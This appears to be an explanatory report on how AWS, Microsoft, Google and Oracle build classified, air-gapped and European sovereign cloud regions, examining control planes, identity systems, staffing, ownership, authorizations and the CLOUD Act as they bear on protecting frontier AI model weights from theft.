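# Air-gapped and sovereign cloud regions as places to train frontier AI

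## What is a cloud control plane, and what does it mean for a region to have its own?

Cloud providers rent out computers that customers reach over a network. The largest providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, group their data centers into regions. Each region is offered and managed as one location, and customers choose which region a machine runs in. AWS builds each region from several physically separate clusters of data centers within one geographic area. Most regions belong to a provider's commercial cloud, which is open to anyone with an account and an internet connection. A smaller number are separate from it. Some of these hold governments' classified information and have no link to the internet. Others, which providers sell in Europe as sovereign clouds, are meant to keep data and operations under one jurisdiction's control, and often remain connected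 to the internet.

Such a place appeals to a company that trains frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time, because it helps protect the models' weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that they deserve special care because producing them takes enormous computing power, data and research, while a thief can abuse a stolen copy with only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves.

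RAND also defined the five security levels that people in this field use to measure protection, each corresponding to a grade of attacker. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. SL3 should withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state agencies. SL5 could plausibly thwart even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for reaching that level.

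### The path of one command

Suppose an engineer at an AI company types a command to start an AWS machine with GPUs, the chips that most AI training runs on. AWS publishes enough about its systems to trace that command from the keyboard to the server.

The engineer first logs in, and Amazon's identity system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), matches the credentials to a known user, role or application. An identity system determines who may give which command, so IAM must also approve the engineer's command to launch a machine. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the request includes the action, the resource, the sender's identity and circumstances such as the network address and the time. IAM checks these against the account's policies. It denies the request by default and approves it only if a policy explicitly allows the action, no policy explicitly denies it, and any organization-wide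 limits also allow it. The exception is the account's root user, whose requests on the account's own resources IAM generally allows.

An approved command goes to the control plane, the software that customers and the provider use to create, inspect, change and delete machines, storage, networks and permissions. To launch a machine, the control plane has to find a physical server with spare capacity, allocate network connections, prepare a disk, generate credentials for the new machine and add its firewall rules, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*.

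Then the control plane contacts the server. Since 2018 AWS has built its rented machines on the Nitro System, hardware it designed itself (AWS, 2024, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*). Each server contains one or more cards that are physically separate from the main board, where the customer's code runs. The primary card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the control plane. It listens for authenticated commands and never opens a connection itself. AWS applies this rule throughout the system and explains it in *Passive communications design*. The controller passes the start command to the hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one server among several virtual machines. The hypervisor then assigns memory, processors and GPUs to the engineer's machine.

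If the machine needs an encrypted disk, such as one that holds saved weights, a second permission check follows. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes this process for a disk that a customer attaches to a running machine. The disk's key is stored only in encrypted form. The control plane sends the encrypted key to a separate key-management service, which decrypts it only if the customer's identity also has permission to decrypt. The service then re-encrypts the key for one particular server and sends it there. The server's Nitro card decrypts the key and holds it in volatile memory while the disk stays attached.

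The data plane then takes over and does the service's ongoing work, such as running computations on the machine and reading and writing data on the disk. A few control-plane commands that take seconds can start a training run that spends months in the data plane. AWS separates the two partly for reliability, since the data plane is simpler and less likely to fail.

### What someone who commands the control plane can do

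Every check on this path tests whether the sender holds a permission, but permissions are records that control-plane commands can rewrite. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role, attaching a policy to a role and changing a password among the IAM control plane's functions. An intruder who took over an administrator's identity could therefore create a new role, grant it the right to decrypt disks, attach a disk of saved weights to a machine they control and copy the weights. Each command would be valid, so the cloud would execute it. A control plane is a root authority in the sense that other protections depend on permissions it can change.

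The provider also has a power that no customer has, because it writes the software beneath customers' machines. AWS can update the firmware on the Nitro cards and replace the entire hypervisor while those machines keep running, and AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* calls the effect on performance nearly imperceptible. This improves security because patches don't have to wait for downtime. It also means that whoever can issue such an update can change the code that isolates customers from one another, probably without the customers noticing.

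Diverse and "globally distributed" engineering teams write that code, according to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*. Every change needs approval from at least one other team member or stakeholder and from a senior engineer in a review program, and must then pass a series of automated tests. Only the automated pipeline can use the key that signs a release, and it logs each use. Releases then go out in waves across regions. A single dishonest engineer would struggle to get malicious code through this process. An attacker who had taken over the pipeline would face far fewer obstacles, though this is an inference from the design and AWS describes no such case.

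Hardware and encryption do remove some powers, chiefly from the provider's own staff. AWS states that nobody, including its most privileged operators, can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer machine's memory or encrypted disks. Operators do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS extending the claim to data on GPUs and on Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. The claim is more believable because the restrictions also make AWS's own work harder. When a subtle fault appears, its engineers sometimes cannot debug it on the production server and must reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

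These are still a provider's claims about its own product, though there has been some outside checking. In *Amazon Web Services Nitro System gets independent affirmation*, AWS vice president Anthony Liguori describes a review of the system's design by the security consultancy NCC Group. A design review is useful evidence that the design contains no back door, but it is weaker evidence about how people run the update pipeline from day to day.

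The protections have gaps that matter for weights. Disk encryption protects against a technician who steals a drive, but the key-management service will decrypt for any identity with the right permission, so an attacker with a stolen administrator's identity can still read the data. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how a customer can narrow this gap with machine images that shut out even its own administrators. The software beneath the machine is harder to guard against. While in use, the disk keys sit unencrypted in the memory of the Nitro cards. Operators and customer code cannot reach them there, but the cards' firmware handles them, so malicious firmware with a valid signature could read them. Encryption also protects only secrecy, so an authorized command to delete a machine or a disk still works when the data is encrypted.

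### Partitions, and the case of GovCloud

Because the control plane has this much authority, it matters where it runs and which regions share it. AWS groups its regions into partitions, each with its own accounts and its own instance of IAM. AWS's *Partitions* describes the boundary between partitions as hard: credentials from one do not work in another, and features that link regions, such as automatic copying of stored files, only work within a partition. The public documentation names a commercial partition, one for China, and one for a US government cloud called GovCloud.

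Regions inside one partition are not fully independent. Most AWS services have a separate control plane in every region, but IAM is one of the few exceptions that AWS lists in *Global services*. AWS runs a single IAM control plane for all its commercial regions in Northern Virginia, which sends changes to every region. Each region has an independent IAM data plane that works from what is essentially a read-only copy of the control plane's data. If a region loses contact with Virginia, it can still authenticate users and approve commands, but its customers might be unable to add a user or withdraw a permission until the link returns.

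A commercial region in Frankfurt or Tokyo thus has its own control plane for machines but not for identity. A region has its own control plane in the full sense only if the commands that create identities and change permissions also run inside it, or at least inside its partition. A region that meets this condition is an isolated region, whether or not it connects to the internet.

GovCloud is the best-documented example. It has two regions, in the western and eastern United States, which share one IAM control plane in the western region. AWS does not let customers create a role that delegates access between a GovCloud account and a commercial one. Only vetted US citizens may administer the regions. GovCloud is not air-gapped, however. An air-gapped region has no network connection to the internet or to the commercial cloud, whereas anyone with GovCloud credentials can reach GovCloud's services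 over the public internet.

Several threads also tie GovCloud to the commercial cloud:

- Every GovCloud account pairs with exactly one commercial account, which receives its bills and shows its usage reports.
- Creating a GovCloud account depends on account-management software in Northern Virginia.
- AWS customer support can issue root access keys for a GovCloud account at the request of the paired commercial account's root user.
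- Some edge services, such as public DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, have their control planes in the commercial partition.

The root keys matter most because they give the holder of a commercial identity a route, through a support process, to the highest authority in a GovCloud account. For anyone who takes this route, the strictness of that process matters more than the partition boundary. Small amounts of data may also leave GovCloud in normal operation through user names, group names and policy documents, so AWS warns customers to keep export-controlled data out of them. A separate partition does not have to work this way. Creating an account in the China partition, for instance, does not rely on Virginia.

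AWS also limits GovCloud to unclassified data, including data at the US Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the department's authorization level for cloud services that hold Secret information. The regions that providers run for Secret and Top Secret work are air-gapped, and data moves in and out of them through a cross-domain solution, a device or system that transfers inspected data between networks of different classification. ICD 705, a US intelligence community directive, governs how agencies build and accredit the rooms where they handle their most sensitive information.

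### Four separations

When a region is described as "isolated" or "sovereign", it is useful to ask about four separate properties, because a provider can supply any of them while leaving others out.

Network separation means that a region has no connection to the internet or to the commercial cloud. If a fault cut a commercial AWS region off from the outside world, the region would have network separation, but it would still apply permissions that came from Virginia and have the same staff and owner. Even a deliberate air gap does not rule out theft. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways to steal model weights.

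Control-plane and identity separation means that the region, or its partition, has its own management software and its own authority over permissions. GovCloud has this separation, although its services are reachable from the internet and Amazon owns it. Amazon also restricts who can staff GovCloud, but it could have given the partition a separate identity and access management (IAM) system and still let its ordinary teams run it.

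Staff separation means that only a defined group of people may administer the region. The group may be cleared staff, who hold a government security clearance, or people vetted only by their employer, as in GovCloud. A provider could impose a citizenship rule on an ordinary commercial region without changing any software. Citizens would then run the region on site, but its permissions would still come from a control plane abroad, and engineers in several countries would still write its hypervisor.

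Ownership and law concern which company owns the region and which governments and courts can give that company orders. A national firm could own the buildings and sign the customer contracts while a foreign provider's control plane managed every server inside. AWS Outposts is a similar arrangement on the scale of a server rack. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes Amazon's hardware running in the customer's own facility. The customer controls physical access to the machines, but Amazon's control plane still manages them.

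## How are the classified regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle built and run?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell clouds for classified work, but much of how they build and run them is secret. The public record consists mostly of product pages and launch announcements. It also includes technical documentation for Google's system, rulings in one contract dispute, and the US Defense Department's rules for cloud providers. The rules make clear some points of architecture that the providers leave vague.

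### What the rules for Secret data settle in advance

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the security requirements for clouds that the Defense Department uses. One of its IL6 rules requires Secret information to stay on dedicated cloud infrastructure, in facilities approved for classified processing at that level or higher (STIG Viewer, *The Mission Owners must select and configure a cloud service offering*, 2025).

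Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes several more requirements. An IL6 cloud counts as part of the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), the department's network for Secret information, and its processing, storage and management planes may connect only to SIPRNet. Customers outside the federal government must have physically separate infrastructure, but software separation is enough between federal agencies.

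The management plane is the network over which administrators and the control plane send commands. If it connects only to SIPRNet, the region cannot take commands or permission changes from the commercial cloud, whereas GovCloud depends on Northern Virginia to create accounts. An IL6 region therefore needs its own control plane and almost certainly its own identity system. This inference rests on a requirement, which is firmer evidence than anything in the marketing material, but a provider's actual design could contain exceptions that the public cannot see.

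Under the same rule, an air-gapped IL6 region has no link to the internet, but Defense Department staff can reach it from their own machines over SIPRNet. An attacker who had broken into SIPRNet would face the region's permission checks much as an internet attacker faces GovCloud's. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers information only up to Secret, so there is less evidence about Top Secret regions.

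### Amazon: a copy of the public cloud for the CIA

Amazon's classified business began with the Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract. In 2012 the CIA asked companies to bid on a cloud for the whole US intelligence community. The terms are on record because IBM, a losing bidder, complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the winner was to install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, modify it where necessary, and operate it, reaching initial operation within 270 days.

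The CIA chose Amazon over IBM for its technical solution, even though it evaluated Amazon's price at $148.06 million and IBM's at $93.9 million.

GAO upheld two of IBM's complaints, one of which is relevant to security. The CIA's original terms required the contractor to promise to keep all the software it supplied free of viruses. After selecting Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit this promise to software that Amazon had developed itself. The narrower promise didn't cover the third-party and open-source products that Amazon's proposal also relied on, including the MySQL database and Red Hat's version of Linux. The CIA's contracting officer testified that the agency would have objected if it had looked at the change more closely.

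GAO recommended reopening the competition. Wheeler (2013), ruling for the Court of Federal Claims in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, found that reopening it was unnecessary, and Amazon kept the contract. The episode is old, but it shows that a classified region runs code written by many parties besides the provider, and that even a careful customer can miss a gap in the provider's responsibility for that code.

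Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) puts the value of the CIA's contract with Amazon at up to $600 million and describes the result as a public cloud on private premises, behind the intelligence community's firewall. Amazon owned the hardware, and its engineers maintained it as they did in the company's public data centers. The CIA wanted to keep receiving Amazon's commercial improvements because it had decided to buy innovation instead of trying to match it. According to Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015), the cloud began going live in August 2014 for use by 17 agencies.

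AWS now runs four classified regions:

- Top Secret-East opened in 2014, which matches the start of the CIA's cloud.
- The first Secret region opened in 2017.
- Top Secret-West opened in 2021. AWS places it more than 1,000 miles from Top Secret-East.
- Secret-West followed in 2025. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* reported the plan in June, and AWS presented the launch at its re:Invent conference that year.

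AWS claims "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret regions. Customers connect from their own networks over dedicated lines. The Secret regions fall under the IL6 rules, so their network should be SIPRNet.

AWS leaves the classified regions out of its public list of partitions, but Prowler's *Regions and Partitions*, the manual for a tool that checks AWS accounts for security faults, mentions "ISO" partitions that are air-gapped from the internet and that the tool has no built-in way to scan. Every AWS partition has its own instance of IAM, so the classified regions almost certainly don't get their permissions from Northern Virginia. AWS doesn't say on its pages whether the two Secret regions share one IAM control plane, as the two GovCloud regions do. If they do, an intruder who took over the control plane in one region could change permissions in both.

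AWS promises round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. This is narrower than promising that only cleared citizens operate the region, although the IL6 rules restrict access to Secret data by citizenship in any case. AWS's pages on the classified regions also don't mention the Nitro System. AWS probably uses it there too, but it is an assumption that AWS's promises about operator access under Nitro apply to these regions.

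AWS's Secret regions are authorized under IL6 and ICD 503, the intelligence community's directive on approving information systems, and its Top Secret regions are authorized under ICD 503. The AWS page on the Top Secret regions mentions no AI chip or training service. The page on the Secret regions advertises machine learning, high-performance computing and generative AI to cleared companies through the Secret Cloud for Industry program, but also names no chip.

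The CIA and Amazon declined to describe the original cloud's capabilities in 2014. The closest published indication of its size is a pricing exercise described in GAO's decision, in which bidders had to price a system that would process 100 terabytes of data on clusters of thousands of ordinary servers. This indicates what the CIA wanted to be able to order thirteen years ago, but not how much Amazon installed. The exercise was about data analysis, so it has no bearing on GPUs.

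### Microsoft: two clouds, one for each classification

The CIA later used more than one supplier under the successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* reported that Google confirmed it had a place on the contract, while AWS would not confirm whether it did. Intelligence agencies can also buy Microsoft's Azure through C2E.

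Microsoft runs separate clouds for the two classifications. Azure Government Secret started with two regions open to selected customers, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5*. Microsoft added a third when the service gained its IL6 and ICD 503 authorizations. According to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*, the three are more than 500 miles apart and cleared US citizens operate them. Agencies already on a classified network reach the regions directly, and others can lease a private line.

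Microsoft's Top Secret cloud came afterwards. Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US Government data classifications* announced that the regions were complete while the government was still working on their accreditation. Microsoft declared Azure Government Top Secret generally available on August 16, 2021, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft unwraps top secret cloud* (2021).

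Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened with more than 60 services, by which time its Secret cloud had grown from about 35 to 73, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*. That announcement mentions "multiple geographically separate regions" but not their number or location. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reports that both classified clouds have their own data centers, fiber and staff of US citizens, separate from commercial Azure's.

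Microsoft now lists more authorizations. It says the Secret cloud has IL6 and ICD 503 authorizations, plus one under JSIG, the Defense Department's rules for special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than its classification alone would. The Top Secret cloud has ICD 503 and JSIG authorizations, and its buildings meet ICD 705. OpenAI's models are available in both clouds.

Microsoft sells its identity system, Entra ID, for both classified and unclassified clouds, and says that Azure Government Secret follows the same architecture as commercial Azure. Neither of these shows where the classified copies of the control plane and identity system run. The IL6 rules require the Secret cloud's copies to run inside that cloud. The air gap implies the same for the Top Secret cloud, because a region meant to stay cut off permanently must contain the software that changes permissions.

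Microsoft has published no more than AWS about training hardware. In announcing its Secret cloud, it promised high-performance computing "to support advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning" but named no GPU. On its current government page, Microsoft advertises Azure Machine Learning, which can train models, but cautions in a footnote that not every product is available in every cloud. The page doesn't show whether the service is available at Secret or Top Secret, or how many chips it would have there.

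### Google: a cloud that arrives in racks

Google took a different approach and documented it far better. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, or GDC, is a packaged cloud that can be installed in Google's buildings or someone else's.

Google's GDC air-gapped is built from zones. According to Google's *Zones in GDC air-gapped*, each zone has four layers: the hardware, the software that manages it, a platform for building services, and the services that customers use. Each zone has a local control plane and never needs a connection to Google Cloud. Google documents this design, whereas the same conclusion about Amazon and Microsoft is an inference.

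Up to six zones can form a universe, which shares a network and a control plane. One identity system covers every zone, so a universe is roughly equivalent to an AWS partition. In GDC, "region" is only a label for zones that are close together, perhaps connected by no more than 50 kilometers of fiber, while separate regions can be hundreds of kilometers apart. Customers can start with a single zone if they accept that one failure may take everything down. With two zones, operators must recover from a failure by hand, and with three or more the system can start the recovery itself.

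Agencies can also connect GDC to an identity provider they already run (Palmer, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*). The agency's directory then identifies the user, and GDC's IAM controls what that user may do. Access to the region therefore depends partly on a directory outside it, and anyone who took over that directory could log in as another user.

The smallest version of GDC is an appliance in a rugged case, for translating speech or reading documents in the field. The rack version starts at four racks, three for customers' work and one for operations. A Google datasheet lists 22 servers in the base configuration, only one of which has GPUs (two pairs of Nvidia's H100 NVL). Each rack draws at most 22 kilowatts.

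Customers can add GPU servers in blocks. An extra compute rack has five slots and would hold about twenty GPUs with a GPU block in every slot. Each GPU server has a 50-gigabit-per-second network link. Training a large model means splitting it across many servers that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a link of that speed is much better suited to running finished models than to training large ones.

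*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced support for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 GPUs and raised the object storage limit from one petabyte per zone to six. It still presents the new machines mainly as hardware for running models. Six petabytes per zone is useful for storing training data and saved weights, but the six-zone limit and rack-by-rack growth suggest a product for agencies with moderate needs.

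For the Secret version there is a public list of what the authorization covers. Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, reviewed in April 2026, includes:

- servers with GPUs, virtual machines and Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across many machines;
- IAM, key management and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys;
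- block and object storage, several databases, logging and intrusion detection;
- Workbench, an environment in which engineers write and test models, and Pipelines, which automates the steps of building one;
- Google's Gemini models and ready-made services for translation, speech and document reading.

The list includes no managed service for large-scale training. Engineers could write their own training jobs and run them on the GPU servers through Kubernetes, as many AI companies do. The list doesn't specify the GPU generation, so it doesn't show whether the B200 or B300 is available at IL6.

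Google's documentation also divides operating authority among three groups. Infrastructure operators install the hardware, deploy the zones, apply patches and respond to incidents. Platform administrators create users, grant access and allocate resources once the system is running. Application operators build and run the organization's applications. Infrastructure operators have the most authority because they can replace the software that everyone else's permissions depend on.

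Those operators may work for Google, a partner or the customer, depending on the contract. Google lets customers manage the platform themselves or have a partner host it. *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (Palmer, 2025) describes a platform that Google itself houses and manages for the Defense Department's Secret data.

In 2024 Google gained approval to host Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence community, but only Top Secret work for the Defense Department. The department did not grant its Secret authorization, IL6, until May 28, 2025. The two communities approve systems separately, and the intelligence community's approval for Top Secret work did not extend to the department's Secret work.

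### Oracle: a region that the customer's staff run

Oracle operates some isolated regions itself and hands others over to customers. It markets the second kind, Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, to defense and intelligence organizations in any country. In its datasheet, Oracle (2026) promises a region with no internet connection and more than 200 services, ready about 12 months after the customer provides an empty data center hall. The smallest version needs about 12 square meters. Customers start with two regions so that one can take over if the other fails.

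The customer or a partner operates the region. Oracle estimates this takes about 50 people at first and fewer as automation improves. Oracle trains these operators to the same standard as its own staff and keeps specialists on call for problems they cannot solve. The operators install the update packages that Oracle sends in. Data leaves only through processes the customer has approved, and the customer controls the logs.

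The datasheet also claims some hardware protections. Oracle designs and tests its own servers and tracks them from the factory to the customer's site. A custom network card isolates customers from each other, and the system wipes and reinstalls each server's firmware whenever it reassigns the machine. Reinstalling the firmware would remove malicious code that a previous user had planted, but not malicious code already in the copy being installed.

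Oracle advertises large-scale training more openly than the other three. It offers the kind of equipment that frontier training needs: GPU clusters that users control directly, without virtual machines, and networking that lets servers read one another's memory with little delay. But the datasheet doesn't give the number of GPUs, and a region of 12 square meters cannot hold many. Oracle's offer to sell such clusters is also weaker evidence than an existing air-gapped region that contains one.

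The datasheet lists no IL6 or ICD 503 authorization. A government that bought the product would presumably have to approve it under its own rules. The datasheet also gives little detail about the control plane and identity system, beyond role-based access that denies requests by default. Both must run inside the region, since it works without external connectivity.

### Two designs compared

Amazon and Microsoft run full regions with their own staff. Agencies rent computing much as they would from the commercial cloud, and the provider's staff handle everything below the customer's machines. Oracle's Isolated Region and customer-managed Google Distributed Cloud are packages that the provider builds and someone else runs.

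The two designs differ in who operates the cloud, and therefore in who can patch the hypervisor, restart the servers and decide when a change goes in. Location is a poor guide to which design a customer has. Amazon owned and operated its first classified cloud, even though it stood on government premises. Google's Secret version is designed as a package, but Google still operates it.

| Offering | Network | Control plane and identity | Staff | Ownership and law |
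|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret and Top Secret | Isolated, by AWS's claim; IL6 rules allow the Secret regions only SIPRNet | Own partition and IAM (inferred) | Cleared US citizens give support, by AWS's claim | US company; Amazon owned the hardware in the CIA's cloud |
| Azure Government Secret and Top Secret | Own fiber and no commercial link, by Microsoft's claim; IL6 rules allow the Secret regions only SIPRNet | Inside each cloud (inferred) | Cleared US citizens operate the Secret cloud; US citizens staff the Top Secret one | US company with dedicated data centers |
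| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Needs no connection to the internet or Google Cloud (documented) | Local control plane in every zone and one IAM per universe (documented) | Google, a partner or the customer; Google manages the IL6 version | US company; Google's buildings or the customer's |
| Oracle Cloud Isolated Region | No internet connection, by Oracle's claim | Inside the region (inferred) | The customer's or a partner's, with Oracle on call | US supplier; the region stands inside the customer's borders |

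The ownership column shows the least separation. That suits an American agency, which wants a provider that American courts can reach. DISA requires that the department's data stay in facilities under exclusive US jurisdiction. A foreign defense ministry that buys Oracle's product controls the building and the staff but still depends on an American company for software and specialist help.

A company that wants to protect its model weights could supply the region's operators itself, so that no employee of the cloud provider would need routine access to the machines that hold the weights. It would have to recruit and clear those people, and it would lose the help of staff who run many such systems. Its operators would also still be installing code that the provider wrote. Under Google's documented procedure, for example, customers carry the software in on a portable drive and compare its checksum,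 a short code computed from the file. A matching checksum shows that the file arrived unchanged, but doesn't rule out that the provider's build was already compromised.

On present evidence, the full regions run by Amazon and Microsoft have more room to grow than Google's and Oracle's offerings. Amazon and Microsoft spread their regions over several data centers. Google's package grows by the rack, up to six zones, and Oracle gives a minimum size but no maximum. Amazon and Microsoft don't publish how much of their space holds GPUs, so their regions may not have more GPUs today.

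### What an authorization examines

All of the American offerings above depend on government authorizations. Providers present these as proof of security, so it matters what officials check.

According to DISA, a provider without a cleared facility must win a contract before it can obtain an IL6 authorization. The contract comes with a form that sets out its security requirements, which allows a defense security agency to clear the provider's buildings. DISA then assesses the service against a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It starts from the baseline that civilian agencies use for cloud services, adds the Defense Department's own requirements, and for IL6 adds a further set for classified information.

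The guide covers vetting of the provider's staff, encryption and separation of data, changes to the service, supply-chain risk, penetration testing and incident reporting. Monitoring continues after approval.

If DISA is satisfied, its authorizing official grants a provisional authorization, which the guide defines as "an acknowledgement of risk". The authorization covers a single service, not the whole company. An official of the agency that wants to use the cloud then decides whether to accept the risk to that agency's own data. DISA can revoke its authorization if the provider stops complying, though the guide describes this as an extreme measure and commits DISA to working with the provider first.

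ICD 503 plays a similar role for the intelligence community. According to GAO, the CIA's contract required an assessment under this directive, which draws on standards from NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems, including protection against malicious code. An ICD 503 authorization covers the information system but not the buildings, which need separate accreditation under ICD 705. This is why Microsoft lists both for its Top Secret cloud.

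These examinations give a customer evidence that no product page can, because officials see designs and test results that the public does not. But the official decides only whether a service meets the listed controls well enough for the government to accept the remaining risk. To meet RAND's SL5, a region would have to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights. A region could satisfy every listed control and still be breached by an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw in the hypervisor, and IL6 and ICD 503 authorizations don't estimate how likely that is.

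DISA's guide warns that flaws in a shared cloud's virtualization software and management systems could serve as back doors or let a provider's privileged users reach customers' data. It says that good configuration removes many of these threats, and that the department may or may not find the rest acceptable. An authorization records that someone has weighed the remaining risk.

What the labels mean also changes over time. Microsoft describes IL6 as requiring only moderate ratings for confidentiality and integrity, and presents Azure Government Secret as the first and only classified cloud with an IL6 authorization at high ratings for both. But DISA's 2025 guide bases IL6 on high ratings for both, so these now appear to be the baseline. A buyer comparing two IL6 services should ask when DISA assessed each one and against which version of the rules.

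An authorization also applies only to listed services, which is why Google publishes its scope page, and a new GPU or training tool may reach the commercial cloud long before the classified one. Nor does an authorization extend to copies of the cloud. If the Defense Department has a provider build a private version of an authorized cloud on the department's premises, officials can use the earlier approval to inform the new assessment, but they must still examine the new buildings and hardware. A region built specially to train a frontier model would very likely need the same examination.

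Only a provider under contract to the Defense Department or another federal agency can offer an IL6 service, and the infrastructure must be physically separate from that of non-federal customers. An AI company therefore cannot rent IL6 protection for a private training run. It would need a government sponsor, or it would have to build something equivalent outside the authorization system and persuade its own assessors that it was as secure.

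## What do Europe's sovereign clouds separate, and from whom?

Europe's sovereign clouds and classified regions are built to counter different threats. Many European governments and companies keep their data with American providers, and they worry that the US government could order a provider to hand over their data or stop serving them. The provider's own staff would carry out the order with valid credentials, so the permission checks that stop an intruder would let them through.

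Three American companies, AWS, Microsoft and Google, hold about 70 percent of the EU cloud market and European providers hold 13 percent, according to a European Parliament study cited in digital-magazin.de's *Cloud* (2026). Reinier van Lanschot, one of two members of the Parliament steering the EU's cloud bill, warned in November 2026 that critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

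### What American law can demand

The CLOUD Act, a US law of March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is stored outside the United States, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. The legal test is whether the company has possession, custody or control of the data, so storing data in Frankfurt does not protect it if the American parent company can access it. The University of Cologne reached the same view of EU data centers in a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, according to digital-magazin.de.

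The act is narrower than some of its critics suggest. AWS told ETN, in *AWS todisti*, that the authorities need an independent court's approval and sufficient grounds for suspecting a particular crime. A provider can also ask an American court to set aside an order that conflicts with foreign law, though the decision is up to that court. The act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

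On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's explicit agreement, he said he could not, as PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Carniaux also said that Microsoft hands over data if it is compelled to.

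He was describing what the law could require, not saying that any transfer had taken place. His answer is still strong evidence, because a company lawyer had good commercial reasons to give the guarantee if he could.

The CLOUD Act doesn't let the US government shut off a cloud service. To do that, the government would probably use sanctions or export controls, which can forbid an American company to serve a named customer or to supply software abroad. Customers that hold their own encryption keys can make an order for their data nearly useless, but holding the keys doesn't prevent a shutoff.

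### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, its response to both threats, on January 15, 2026 (Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026)). The first region is in the German state of Brandenburg, and the company has announced a €7.8 billion investment.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is a separate partition, like GovCloud, with its own instance of IAM. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud* lists it alongside a partition for the American intelligence community, which suggests that Amazon's classified regions also have a separate identity system.

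Accounts in the European partition are more independent than those in GovCloud, which are each tied to a commercial account. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, describes separate billing, account and identity systems that run entirely on the European infrastructure. Customers open new accounts there, and an account in the global cloud gives no access. There should therefore be no equivalent of the support route through which a commercial account can obtain GovCloud root keys.

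AWS also moved two less visible dependencies to Europe, DNS and certificates. DNS is the internet's naming system. The European cloud has its own name servers, whose names use only European top-level domains, such as .eu or .de. A name ending in .com would depend on the American company that runs that domain. Certificates are the digital credentials a server uses to prove its identity to a browser or program. AWS planned a dedicated European root authority for them, and Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports that European trust service providers handle the certificate services.

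Customers' content stays in the EU unless they choose to move it, as does the metadata they create, including roles, permissions, labels and configurations. This is stricter than GovCloud, where AWS warns that user names and policy documents may leave. Some of Amazon's own operational data leaves the EU, including internal system metrics that its global teams use for capacity planning, performance monitoring and security. If detailed enough, these metrics might reveal the size and timing of a large training run, but they would not contain the model's weights.

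Only staff who live and work in the EU may operate the cloud or enter its data centers. AWS is gradually moving to a team of only EU citizens, but for now the team also includes other EU residents. These residence and nationality rules don't amount to a security clearance. The European staff may consult technical specialists elsewhere in AWS, under procedures that AWS says it will monitor.

AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, a German holding company, has three German subsidiaries, which respectively employ the operating staff, own and run the infrastructure, and hold the certificates. The holding company is run by managing directors who are EU nationals living in the EU. An advisory board, legally required to act in the sovereign cloud's best interest, advises on matters such as access controls and independent operation. AWS now says the board has five members, two of whom are not affiliated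 with Amazon.

Amazon owns all of this. Its design document names Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, in Luxembourg, as the contracting party for customers in the EU, so they sign with Amazon's general European business even though the German companies operate the service.

### What would keep running without America

AWS claims that the cloud could operate indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. According to Turner, writing in digit.fyi at the launch, the company says this would be true even if the United States imposed restrictions. To make that plausible, Amazon has promised that authorized employees living in the EU will have independent access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain the service (The Stack's *AWS EU sovereign cloud*).

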